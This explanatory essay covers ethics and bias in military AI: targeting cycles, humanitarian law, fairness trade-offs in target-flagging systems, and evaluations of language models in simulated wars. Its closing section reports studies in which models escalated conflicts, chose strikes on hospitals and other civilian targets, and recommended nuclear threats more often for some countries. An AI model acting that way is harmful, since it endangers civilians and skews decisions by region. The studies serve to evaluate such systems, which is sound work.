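# Moral decisions in military operations that use AI: bias, responsibility and shared judgement between operators and machines

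## Where moral choices arise in military decisions that use AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets, estimate how many civilians a strike may kill and compare plans of attack. In most of these uses a person still gives the final order, but the software and the people who configured it have already shaped what that person sees, which options look reasonable and how certain the evidence appears. Some of the questions that arise are factual and can be answered with better information, while others are questions of value, such as how much danger to bystanders a military gain can justify. Much of the ethical debate about military AI concerns who answers the questions of value, and whether anyone notices when a software setting has fixed an answer in advance.

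### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision support system is software that gives a commander or operator information, predictions or recommendations, which they may accept or reject. The operator uses the system and acts on, approves or rejects its output, while the commander has authority over the operation. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that such software can filter and flag information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action, for example by nominating a target. Older systems ran on hand-written rules. Current interest is mainly in machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, and in large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Targeting attracts most of the attention, but *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown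 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that these tools could benefit nearly any military process that turns large volumes of mixed data into decisions.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications even include landmines. The Just Security essay *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts the Israeli Harpy drone as arguably autonomous because from the early 1990s it could find and destroy radar emitters by itself. The V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025, can reportedly use AI to select and strike targets without a radio link to an operator.

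An autonomous weapon that classifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. How much protection this provides depends on whether the person can spot the error. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, makes that less likely.

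Some legal scholars therefore dispute that decision-support systems are harmless. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine Israel's reported use of such systems, including Lavender and Gospel, since October 2023. They argue that the software now contributes to identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

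### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy often describe the human role by its place in a "loop", meaning the repeated sequence of observing, deciding and acting. The terms correspond to categories in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), written for the US Congress, sets them side by side:

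- With a person in the loop, the weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive's term is "semi-autonomous".
- With a person on the loop, the weapon can select and attack by itself while an operator watches and can halt it.
- With the person out of the loop, the weapon needs no further human intervention after activation.

The same weapon can move between these categories, because whether it counts as autonomous depends partly on orders and settings. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which its US maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023, however, that the operator must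 make the final decision on each target, which would put the operator in the loop.

The boundaries between the categories are also unclear in some cases. Suppose a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular formation of tanks, and the formation scatters in the twenty minutes before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, since a person selected the group but not the individual tank that a drone eventually hits.

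The loop terms are even less informative for decision support. A person who clicks "approve" on a machine's recommendation is in the loop by definition, whether they spent two hours or ten seconds on the evidence. Critics who want a stricter test use the term "meaningful human control", which requires that people keep enough knowledge, time and power over a system for its use of force to be their own decision.

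### What the law requires of an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, covers AI as it covers every other means of warfare. In its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the International Committee of the Red Cross names distinction, proportionality and precautions among the rules that any use of force must satisfy, and adds that humans remain legally responsible.

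Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. A civilian building can become a military object through its use if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school may meet both conditions while it houses a headquarters, then stop meeting them within days because the headquarters has moved out.

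Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Harm includes death, injury and damage to civilian objects. Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available beforehand, so civilian harm that exceeds expectations does not by itself prove a breach. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify.

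Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm, such as verifying the target, choosing a smaller weapon, waiting for a street to empty or giving a warning. The duty is separate from proportionality and, in practice, comes before it. If a commander could have spared two bystanders by waiting half an hour without any military disadvantage, the strike can be unlawful even though two deaths would not have been excessive.

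### A decision moves through the targeting cycle

Militaries organise these judgements in a targeting cycle, a standard sequence of steps from setting an operation's aims to reviewing its results. The US version, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases, and other forces use similar models. Staff often work on several phases at once or return to an earlier one.

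In a hypothetical case, a decision support system flags a building as an enemy command post with a confidence of 0.8. Analysts believe six civilians are nearby, and the commander has an hour to decide.

**Setting aims.** The cycle starts with the operation's aims. Commanders express these partly through the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose, limits and desired end that subordinates use to decide what their orders do not cover. In the invented case, the intent might be to stop the enemy from coordinating a counter-attack while keeping the town fit to live in. Blanchard and Bruun consider AI support at this level more an aspiration than a reality, although wargames that use AI may influence the aims indirectly.

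**Finding and verifying a target.** AI does far more at this stage. It can search sensor data for a given type of object, or flag people whose recorded habits resemble those of people already under suspicion. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US commanders can use the Maven Smart System with Anthropic's Claude model to list targets by criteria such as "radar station". Verification means checking such a result against other evidence. The order of a list also matters, because staff with limited time look hardest at whatever the software ranks first.

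The machine's role is also growing fastest in this part of the cycle. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on software agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had approved a new, unpublished targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new doctrine would allow AI to start some steps under human supervision, whereas under the older rules an operator starts every action. A US official told Bloomberg, however, that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

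**Estimating civilian harm.** Staff combine imagery, population figures and data on weapon effects to predict which civilians an attack would kill or injure. AI might improve the estimate by mapping vital infrastructure or detecting people passing through the area. Existing models often leave out secondary explosions and slower effects, such as the loss of a water supply, and an AI system built on the same categories would produce estimates with the same omissions more quickly.

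**Choosing a weapon.** Software can list the available weapons and compare their likely effects. One US start-up has advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, that helps choose the munition for a target. A smaller warhead might spare most of the six civilians but leave the command post half working.

**Approval.** A person with the necessary authority now weighs the case. In some militaries, commanders have set a non-combatant casualty value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. If the value is three and staff expect the chosen weapon to kill four of the six civilians, a superior must decide. If it is five, the commander on the spot may decide. The value determines who can approve a strike, not whether the strike is legal, so a strike below it can still be disproportionate. Critics fear that officers come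 to treat it as an allowance. The United States sometimes set the value at zero, and had dropped the concept from its doctrine by 2018.

US officials place moral responsibility for the whole cycle on this step. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026. In reporting his remark, CNN noted that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the chain they may use AI. An officer can therefore make the final decision after software has supplied the target, the harm estimate and the list of weapons.

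**Strike.** AI can help track the target until the attack. One Israeli system reportedly uses mobile phone location to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. An autonomous weapon operates only at this step, when it applies a general description of targets to a particular object. People wrote that description earlier, sometimes during the weapon's design.

After an attack, staff assess whether it achieved its purpose and whom it harmed, and AI can compare images from before and after. The quality of this assessment affects the next strike, because staff cannot find out that the estimates of civilian deaths were too low unless someone counts the dead.

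### Questions of fact and value-laden choices

"Is this a command post?" has a true answer, even if nobody in the headquarters knows it. "Is this harm excessive?" differs in kind. Two officers could agree on every detail of the building, the blast and the six people nearby and still disagree about whether to strike. A value-laden choice is one that more facts alone cannot settle. The invented case contains both kinds of question, usually in pairs:

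| Factual question | Value-laden choice that goes with it |
|---|---|
| Is an enemy headquarters working in the building now? | How sure must the commander be before striking? |
| How many of the six civilians would each weapon kill or injure? | How much harm to them would be excessive for this gain? |
| What would the enemy lose, and for how long? | How much is that loss worth? |
| What could another drone flight reveal within the hour? | How much danger should the commander's own troops bear during the wait? |
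| How likely is each weapon to destroy the post? | How much of that likelihood should the commander give up for a smaller blast? |

The columns overlap somewhat. If an enemy officer sleeps in a flat and sometimes takes calls there, observers may know everything about the flat and still disagree about whether to call it a "command post". Whoever labelled the software's training examples had to settle such cases. The software then applies that person's answer to every flat it examines, and the screen shows only a label and a number.

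The number can hide a value too. Software of this kind usually has a confidence threshold, the score above which it reports a find. Suppose that staff treat the threshold as the point at which a strike becomes acceptable, and that the score is an honest probability, so that eight in ten buildings with a score of 0.8 really are command posts. Let *p* be that probability, *W* the badness of striking a building that is not a command post, and *M* the badness of leaving a real one alone. Striking has the lower expected cost when

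(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *M*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

A threshold of 0.8 is therefore right only for someone who regards a wrong strike as exactly four times as bad as a missed command post. At 0.5 the two errors count equally, and at 0.95 the wrong strike counts nineteen times as much. An engineer may have picked 0.8 for a practical reason, such as keeping the number of alerts manageable. The setting still implies the four-to-one judgement, and the commander may never learn of it.

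This formula simplifies real decisions. Many systems produce scores that are not accurate probabilities, commanders draw on other intelligence, and the calculation leaves out the six civilians, whom a strike would endanger even if the building is a command post. The law requires reasonable certainty about the target but does not specify a figure. Still, the formula shows why accuracy tests cannot determine the correct threshold. They can measure how often the system errs at each setting, but someone must then decide which errors are worse.

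A higher threshold can protect civilians or endanger them, depending on what the system looks for. If it looks for command posts, a higher threshold means fewer wrong alerts and so fewer occasions to strike the wrong building. But when the system looks for civilians near a target, there are fewer warnings, and more people go unnoticed before the strike.

Battlefield triage, in which medics sort casualties because they cannot treat everyone at once, involves a second kind of moral decision. Software may predict each patient's chance of survival, but medics cannot tell from that prediction alone whether they should first treat the patient with the best chance, the one in the most pain or the one from their own unit.

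## How bias enters a military AI system and whom it harms

Bias in military AI, as the term is used here, is a systematic skew in a system's design, data or use that makes it err more against some people or objects than others. For example, a system may detect light-skinned civilians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. Governments that raise bias in arms talks mean systems that treat people unfairly because of race, gender, class or a similar trait. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that some experts use the word more broadly, for any tendency to treat some things differently from others. Every targeting system has to do this, as when a drone programmed to attack one type of enemy tank ignores lorries and tractors.

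SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, covers only unintentional bias. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, adds that a military could also deliberately program a machine to target people with certain identity markers.

There is little direct evidence of bias in military AI. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), a report by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that examples of bias in civilian AI are easy to find but that few researchers had studied bias in military AI. Most of the military examples below are therefore plausible rather than documented. SIPRI drew many of its examples from a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical attacks.

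### Bias from society

SIPRI distinguishes three sources of bias: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use. The first is society, because training data carry over the inequalities of the places and institutions that produced them. Some groups hardly appear in the data. If few training images show people in wheelchairs, the software may fail to detect a wheelchair user near a target. Other groups appear too often in one role. SIPRI notes that skewed media coverage has put more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists online than of white ones, so a system trained on such pictures may more readily identify black people as threats.

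Developers can also mistake one group's features for universal ones. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of software that learns what a protected building looks like from Western architecture, such as churches. Another example is a model of weapon effects that treats the male body as standard, which could misjudge the harm to women and children.

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead, because it reflects where people looked. Suppose an army has watched one valley for years and largely ignored the next. Its files will correctly show that it found most known fighters in the first valley, and software trained on those files will treat that valley's residents as more suspicious. Deleting ethnicity or religion from the data may not help, since machine learning can pick up the same pattern from correlated details such as address or dialect.

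### Bias from data processing and algorithm development

Before a system can learn to recognise a fighter, someone has to label examples as "fighter" or "civilian". In *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, Bode and Bhila (2024) argue that the labels behind "kill lists" are likely to contain stereotypes, such as the idea that any devout Muslim is "extreme". They also point to Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone footage and other intelligence. Its first purpose was to help label data for the campaign against Islamic State, so its developers had particular groups of people in mind from the start.

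Labels also come from past operations, and some of those are doubtful. A US account of deaths in Somalia classed one of the dead as a terrorist without explanation, although he was apparently not even "associated with al Shabaab", the local armed group (The Intercept, 2019). If developers used such a record as a training example, the software would treat that person's habits as signs of terrorism. Labels can also go out of date. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that the Pentagon relied on outdated data and imagery, along with the Maven system, in a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran.

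Many systems rely on proxies, which are indirect signs of something that sensors cannot measure. No sensor can detect membership of an armed group, and fighters in civil wars often wear no uniform, so developers use signs such as prepaid phone cards or groups of men with rifles. In a summary of their report, Bruun and Bo explain that both signs can fail, because migrant workers may use prepaid cards heavily and men in some cultures carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate.

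"Male of military age" is an older proxy, and a weak one. If a town of 10,000 people has 100 fighters, all of them among its 2,000 men of fighting age, looking only at those men raises the share of fighters from 1% to 5%. But 19 out of 20 of the men are still civilians. The proxy also biases targeting against civilian men. Acheson compares such profiling with American "signature strikes", in which drone operators attacked people because of their observed behaviour, without substantial intelligence on who they were.

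Software can combine many weak proxies into one score. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates this with a fictional man and techniques that Airwars says advanced militaries already use. The man scores seven out of ten for how likely he is to belong to the enemy army, and the system classifies everyone at seven or above as a member. His score rests partly on six phone calls to enemy soldiers, the soldiers among his online contacts and trips past an enemy base. A soldier's brother or the garrison's baker might score just as high. These clues are not independent, because a man with a brother in the army will naturally phone him, share friends with him online and travel to see him.

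The training method can also introduce bias. Developers usually train a model to reduce its average error across all examples. If 2% of the examples come from a minority group, the model could get all of them wrong and lose only two percentage points of accuracy. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concept of algorithmic bias, notes that such technical choices can make a model learn more from majority groups or prioritise accuracy on their cases.

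### Bias from use

A system that worked well in testing may work badly elsewhere. Blanchard and Bruun describe a threat-detection tool trained on data from rural areas that becomes inaccurate in a city. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Those models are now years old. The figures also measure overall accuracy, so they cannot show whether the errors fell more heavily on one group.

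Even if a system stays where its data were collected, the data no longer match the population once war causes people to flee, change their routes or lose their phones. SIPRI cites estimates that people with disabilities make up about 16% of a population in peacetime and up to 30% during conflict. A model of civilian movement built before the war would therefore fit fewer of the people it covers as the war continues.

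Using a system can also strengthen its bias. Bode and Bhila describe software that repeatedly flags people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood. If analysts accept the flags and return them to the system as confirmed cases, the next version will link that neighbourhood with threats more strongly. Automation bias makes this more likely because it leads operators to reject fewer of the machine's mistakes.

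### Two districts and one system

An invented example shows how much harm a modest difference in error rates can do. Two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 residents, of whom 1% are fighters. The same software screens both districts and finds 90% of the fighters in each. It wrongly flags 2% of civilians in North and 8% in South, perhaps because its developers collected most of their data in North.

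| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Civilians wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 | 198 | 792 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 31% | 10% |
| Share of all residents classified correctly | 97.9% | 92.0% |

In both districts, most of the people flagged are civilians, because civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1 and even a small error rate means many of them are wrongly flagged. But a civilian in South is four times as likely to be flagged as one in North.

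A developer could truthfully report that the system is 95% accurate across the two districts. That figure obscures the bias because it averages the districts together, and because almost all the correct decisions it counts are civilians whom the software did not flag. A program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate but useless. To find the bias, testers need the false-alarm rate and the share of flags that are correct for each district separately.

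### Why fairness measures conflict

The obvious fix is to make the system equally reliable in both districts, which could mean more than one thing. It could mean equal error rates, so that a civilian has the same risk of being wrongly flagged in either district and a fighter has the same chance of being missed. It could also mean calibration, so that a given score corresponds to the same probability of being a fighter in either district. For example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 would be fighters in North, and the same would be true in South. If the system gives only a yes-or-no flag, the equivalent requirement is that the same share of flagged people are fighters in each district.

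An identity that Chouldechova published in 2017, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, shows why these aims collide. Let *b* be the share of fighters in a district, *v* the share of flagged people who really are fighters, *m* the share of fighters the system misses and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags. Then

*f* = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*).

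The formula follows from counting. In a district of *N* people, the system flags *N* × *b* × (1 − *m*) fighters and, for each of them, (1 − *v*) / *v* civilians. Dividing the number of flagged civilians by the number of civilians in the district, *N* × (1 − *b*), gives *f*. If two districts have the same *v* and *m* but different shares of fighters, *f* must differ between them.

Suppose now that engineers have brought the false-alarm rate down to 2% in both districts, while the share of fighters in South has risen to 5%. The system flags 450 of South's 500 fighters and 190 of its 9,500 civilians, so 70% of flagged people there are fighters. In North the figure is still 31%. Although the error rates are equal, an operator who learned to trust flags in South would be wrong more than two times in three in North. The engineers could instead adjust the system so that 70% of flagged people are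 fighters in both districts, while still finding 90% of fighters. The system could then wrongly flag only 38 civilians in North, or 0.4%, against 2% in South. Civilians in South would be about five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in North, because more fighters live near them.

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives only two exceptions, which are that what the system looks for is equally common in each group or that the system separates the cases perfectly. Neither is likely in a war. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a partial solution. A system can produce both calibrated scores and yes-or-no classifications with equal error rates, because these are two separate outputs. But an operator who sees only the classification still cannot assume that it means the same thing in both districts.

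Someone therefore has to choose a measure of fairness, and the right one depends on the task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal miss rates across groups may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-alarm rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. By the same reasoning, software that nominates people as targets should have equal false-alarm rates across groups, since a false alarm could kill a civilian. Software that searches for civilians before a strike should be no more likely to miss civilians from one group than from another.

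*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against the first of these standards, equal false-alarm rates (also called false-positive rates), as a measure of fairness. One difficulty is that a district with many ambiguous cases, such as armed farmers, will produce more false alarms even if the software applies the same standard of evidence to everyone. But the farmers face the same danger whether the false alarms come from a flawed model or from ambiguous evidence.

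### What bias does to legal compliance

No rule of international humanitarian law mentions bias, so SIPRI's 2025 report examines how existing duties apply when a biased system flags a protected person or overlooks one.

A wrong flag can lead a force to breach the duty of distinction. Experts disagree on how far the law allows general target profiles. Some told SIPRI that the duty requires a judgement about each person in context, which a broad profile such as "armed men in a group" cannot provide. Others hold that the law gives armed forces wide discretion over profiles. SIPRI concludes that a criterion falls outside this discretion if it is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable, systematic errors. On that view, the wrong flags in South are much harder to defend once the force has seen separate test results for the two districts.

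Surrender is particularly hard for an AI system to recognise. The law forbids attacks on fighters who surrender, and SIPRI's workshop considered an autonomous weapon that would hold fire if it detected arms raised above the head. Participants pointed out that people in different cultures may surrender in other ways, and they broadly agreed that a weapon that could not recognise those gestures could not lawfully attack people. Surrender is also rare, so there are few examples for a system to learn from.

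A system that overlooks civilians distorts the judgement of proportionality. In the earlier command-post case, staff expected four civilian deaths, one above the casualty value, so a superior had to decide. If the software had counted civilians by their phones and missed one of the four, the local commander could have approved the strike without referring it to a superior, and might have judged the harm reasonably on the figures available. SIPRI therefore holds that whether proportionality was breached depends largely on whether someone could or should have foreseen the bias.

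Bias is most likely to put a force in breach of the duty to take precautions in attack. This duty covers planning as well as the attack itself. It can be violated without intent, and a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough. SIPRI argues that the duty may extend to design, so training a system only on material from Western media could already fall short. An operator who acts on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or verifying the target would breach the duty, even if the attack did not violate the principle of distinction.

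International humanitarian law also bans "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination by race, sex, religion or similar criteria. The ban clearly protects prisoners and others in a force's power. Bode and Bhila apply it to biased military AI, whereas SIPRI considers it unsettled whether the ban covers targeting. SIPRI's caution seems better founded, since states have said little on the point. The practical difference may be small, because the duty to spare civilians already covers every civilian.

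### Technical and operational remedies

The first remedy for bias is better data. Developers can collect recent images from the area of operations, include data on its minorities and dialects, and create synthetic examples of rare cases. But collecting detailed local data requires more surveillance of the people the remedy is supposed to protect. Developers also may not know where the system will be used, especially when a military product builds on a general-purpose model that a private company trained. A battle may also make earlier data out of date.

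Removing information about group membership can make a system useless for prediction, even though it looks like a simpler solution. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when an outcome is more common in some groups than in others, removing all trace of the group, both overall and among cases with the same outcome, also removes everything useful for predicting that outcome. In the example above, the system could no longer tell fighters from civilians.

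Testing by group and region would have exposed the gap between North and South, but it needs many confirmed cases from each group. If testers know of only 20 fighters from a minority and the software finds 18, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Testers also have to decide which groups to compare. A system might treat men and women equally and both districts equally, yet do badly with young women in South. Company secrecy can block access to the training data. Some officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without such access, but it is unclear whether other governments would insist on it.

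Limits on use can work even when some flaws go unfound. Most of SIPRI's experts wanted to keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas and to restrict them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, whose status does not depend on how people behave around them. For decision support, SIPRI recommends cross-checking each output against other sources. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and calls for a moratorium on AI as a basis for targeting decisions. These limits are probably the most dependable remedies. But they rule out or slow down the uses that make AI attractive, such as finding fighters without uniforms and producing targets quickly, so commanders under pressure will be tempted to relax them.

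Monitoring in the field is meant to catch errors that the tests missed, but it depends on ground truth, the verified facts against which engineers check a system's output, and these are often unavailable in war. Suppose a force kills 100 of the people flagged in South in the original example, about 90 of whom are civilians. If staff record each of the dead as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, and proof emerges for only five, the software will appear to have been right 95 times out of 100. If engineers then retrain it on those records, they will add about 85 false labels to its training data.

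Official and outside counts do differ by about that much. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American action there since 2007 has killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. Outside counts have weaknesses too. An analysis on Hiiraan Online warns that using Airwars' Somalia data without caveats can lead to misplaced conclusions.

The gap also varies by place. Airwars found that the United States had conceded 3% of even the most conservative estimates of civilian harm in the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, compared with over a third of the casualties alleged in Mosul in Iraq. A test against the official record could therefore make a targeting system look safer in Deir Ezzor only because the United States had accepted fewer of the claims made there.

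Corrections often arrive late or not at all. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), a Defense Department report made public in August 2026 acknowledged those deaths, which occurred in Yemen in 2025. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Even the use of AI may go unrecorded. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that a senior US official boasted that AI had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq in 2024, but US Central Command later said it "did not know" about it.

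Better records would not solve the whole problem. *Falling under the radar* (Bode, 2024) argues that bias is as much social as technical. Engineers can measure how often a profile is wrong, but that measurement does not establish whether a force should be profiling a neighbourhood at all.

### Whether AI reduces prejudice or spreads it

Human judgement, the alternative to AI, also has a poor record. Bruun and Bo acknowledge that unconscious assumptions have led military personnel to decisions with dire humanitarian consequences throughout history. Software does not become frightened or vengeful, and it applies the same criteria at the end of a night shift as at the start. Engineers can run it on thousands of test cases and, if they find a bias, correct every copy with one update, which an army cannot do with its officers' private assumptions.

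Acheson replies that AI amplifies human bias, because small groups of programmers, instructed by even fewer decision-makers, write their ideas about people into the software. A prejudiced analyst can review only so many people in a week, and a colleague with different assumptions may notice the mistakes. But if every headquarters uses the same software, they all make the same mistake, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Bruun and Bo add that faster systems leave users less time to spot a skewed recommendation.

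Both arguments can hold for the same machine. A single update can correct a bias in every copy of a system, but only if someone has measured it, and an unmeasured bias spreads just as easily. The case for AI is therefore strongest for tasks with good ground truth, such as recognising tanks, and weakest for identifying fighters without uniforms.

Field evidence does not yet show whether AI makes strikes more or less precise. Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five. These figures do not support the claim that AI made the strikes more precise, but they cannot show that it made them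 worse, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived and his administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve them. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so researchers cannot compare those strikes with the rest.

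## How language models choose targets in simulated conflicts

Because armed forces seldom disclose which strikes involved AI, researchers use simulations to learn how the software might behave in war. Recent simulations mostly test large language models. The researcher tells the model that it leads or advises a country, describes a crisis and asks it to choose from a list of actions. The researcher can run the same crisis dozens of times and count the model's choices.

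### How a simulation reveals default values

A language model learns by predicting text, and its developer usually trains it further with people's ratings of its answers. Neither stage normally involves a decision about how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth. Yet a model that must choose between bombing the bridge and opening peace talks will choose something, and over many runs its choices imply an order of priorities. These priorities are default values: they apply when the user has given no instruction on the point, and nobody set them on purpose. (Developers can also adjust a model's priorities deliberately, as some research on battlefield triage does.)

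*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured which factors most affect 20 models' decisions about war by default. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described five factors as either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Comparing a model's scores when a factor was high with its scores when that factor was low shows how much the factor counted. Without being told to prioritise either, 17 of the 20 models gave the most weight to the chance of success and the other three to civilian victims.

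Longer simulations let events build up. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues (summarised in Stanford HAI, 2024), language models played countries in a crisis. After each simulated day, a separate "world model" described the consequences. All five models escalated, and the only one not trained on human feedback was the most escalatory and unpredictable. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have reused the study's design.

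### Drinkall's targeting benchmark

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted it to study which targets models attack. One model played all six fictional countries in an air war, which began when Oceana launched a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. Each simulation lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country received profiles of all six countries, a history of events and a menu of 30 actions. It could choose up to three actions and send any number of messages.

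The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The law has no dual-use category, so a strike on one may or may not be lawful. A strike on a purely civilian target would breach the principle of distinction if a person approved it.

Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through 30 simulations each, 90 in all, and defined four measures:

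- The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation.
- The dual-use target rate is the same average for dual-use targets.
- The mean simulated non-combatant casualty value is the average number of civilian deaths assigned to each strike, across all the civilian and dual-use strikes that a model chose.
- The maximum simulated non-combatant casualty value takes the highest figure from each simulation and averages those peaks.

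Each type of target has a fixed casualty figure: 5 deaths for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Suppose that in one simulation the six countries bomb nine bridges and one hospital. This counts as nine dual-use strikes and one civilian strike. The mean casualty value is (9 × 5 + 210) / 10 = 25.5, and the maximum is 210.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
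| Simulations with any civilian strike, out of 30 | 20 | about 10 | 5 |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Drinkall reports breaches of distinction in 16.7% of simulations with Gemini, the lowest rate of the three models, and 66.7% with Llama, the highest. A simulation counted as a breach if any of the six countries struck a civilian target even once. Each country could take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 per simulation, and a program that picked at random from the menu would make about 42 civilian strikes. All three models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, although none did so reliably.

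The civilian strikes also came in clusters. In simulations with civilian strikes, all three models averaged about five, so the models differed mainly in how many simulations had any. The strikes may cluster because every country sees the public history, so one attack on a hospital could make the next more likely. Llama and Gemini were the only pair that differed significantly in the number of civilian strikes, and the three models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes.

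Across all models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall treats this as growing tolerance for civilian harm. Each type of target has a fixed value, so the rise means that the mix of targets shifted from those like bridges towards those like hospitals. The share of turns with any civilian strike also rose, from 2.5% to 25.3%. But the simulation assigns no military value to any target, so it cannot show whether a model would accept more deaths for the same military gain, as a test of proportionality would need to.

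The casualty values are rough. Drinkall averaged the three deadliest matching attacks in a conflict database. The hospital figure of 210 includes one event with 471 deaths and would be 80 without it. The value for a refugee camp is 86 in the main text but 64 in the appendix. The counts of civilian strikes do not depend on these values, so they are more reliable.

### Regional bias

Drinkall set ten of each model's simulations in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, changing only the name of the region. The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but it did affect some dual-use strikes. Gemini chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East, and 56% more in Eastern Europe, than in the South China Sea. Llama chose 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations for each model and region, the study could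 easily have missed smaller differences. The countries also stayed fictional, which made the test a mild one.

Models' recommendations differ more when scenarios name real countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models as advisers to real states in scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical.

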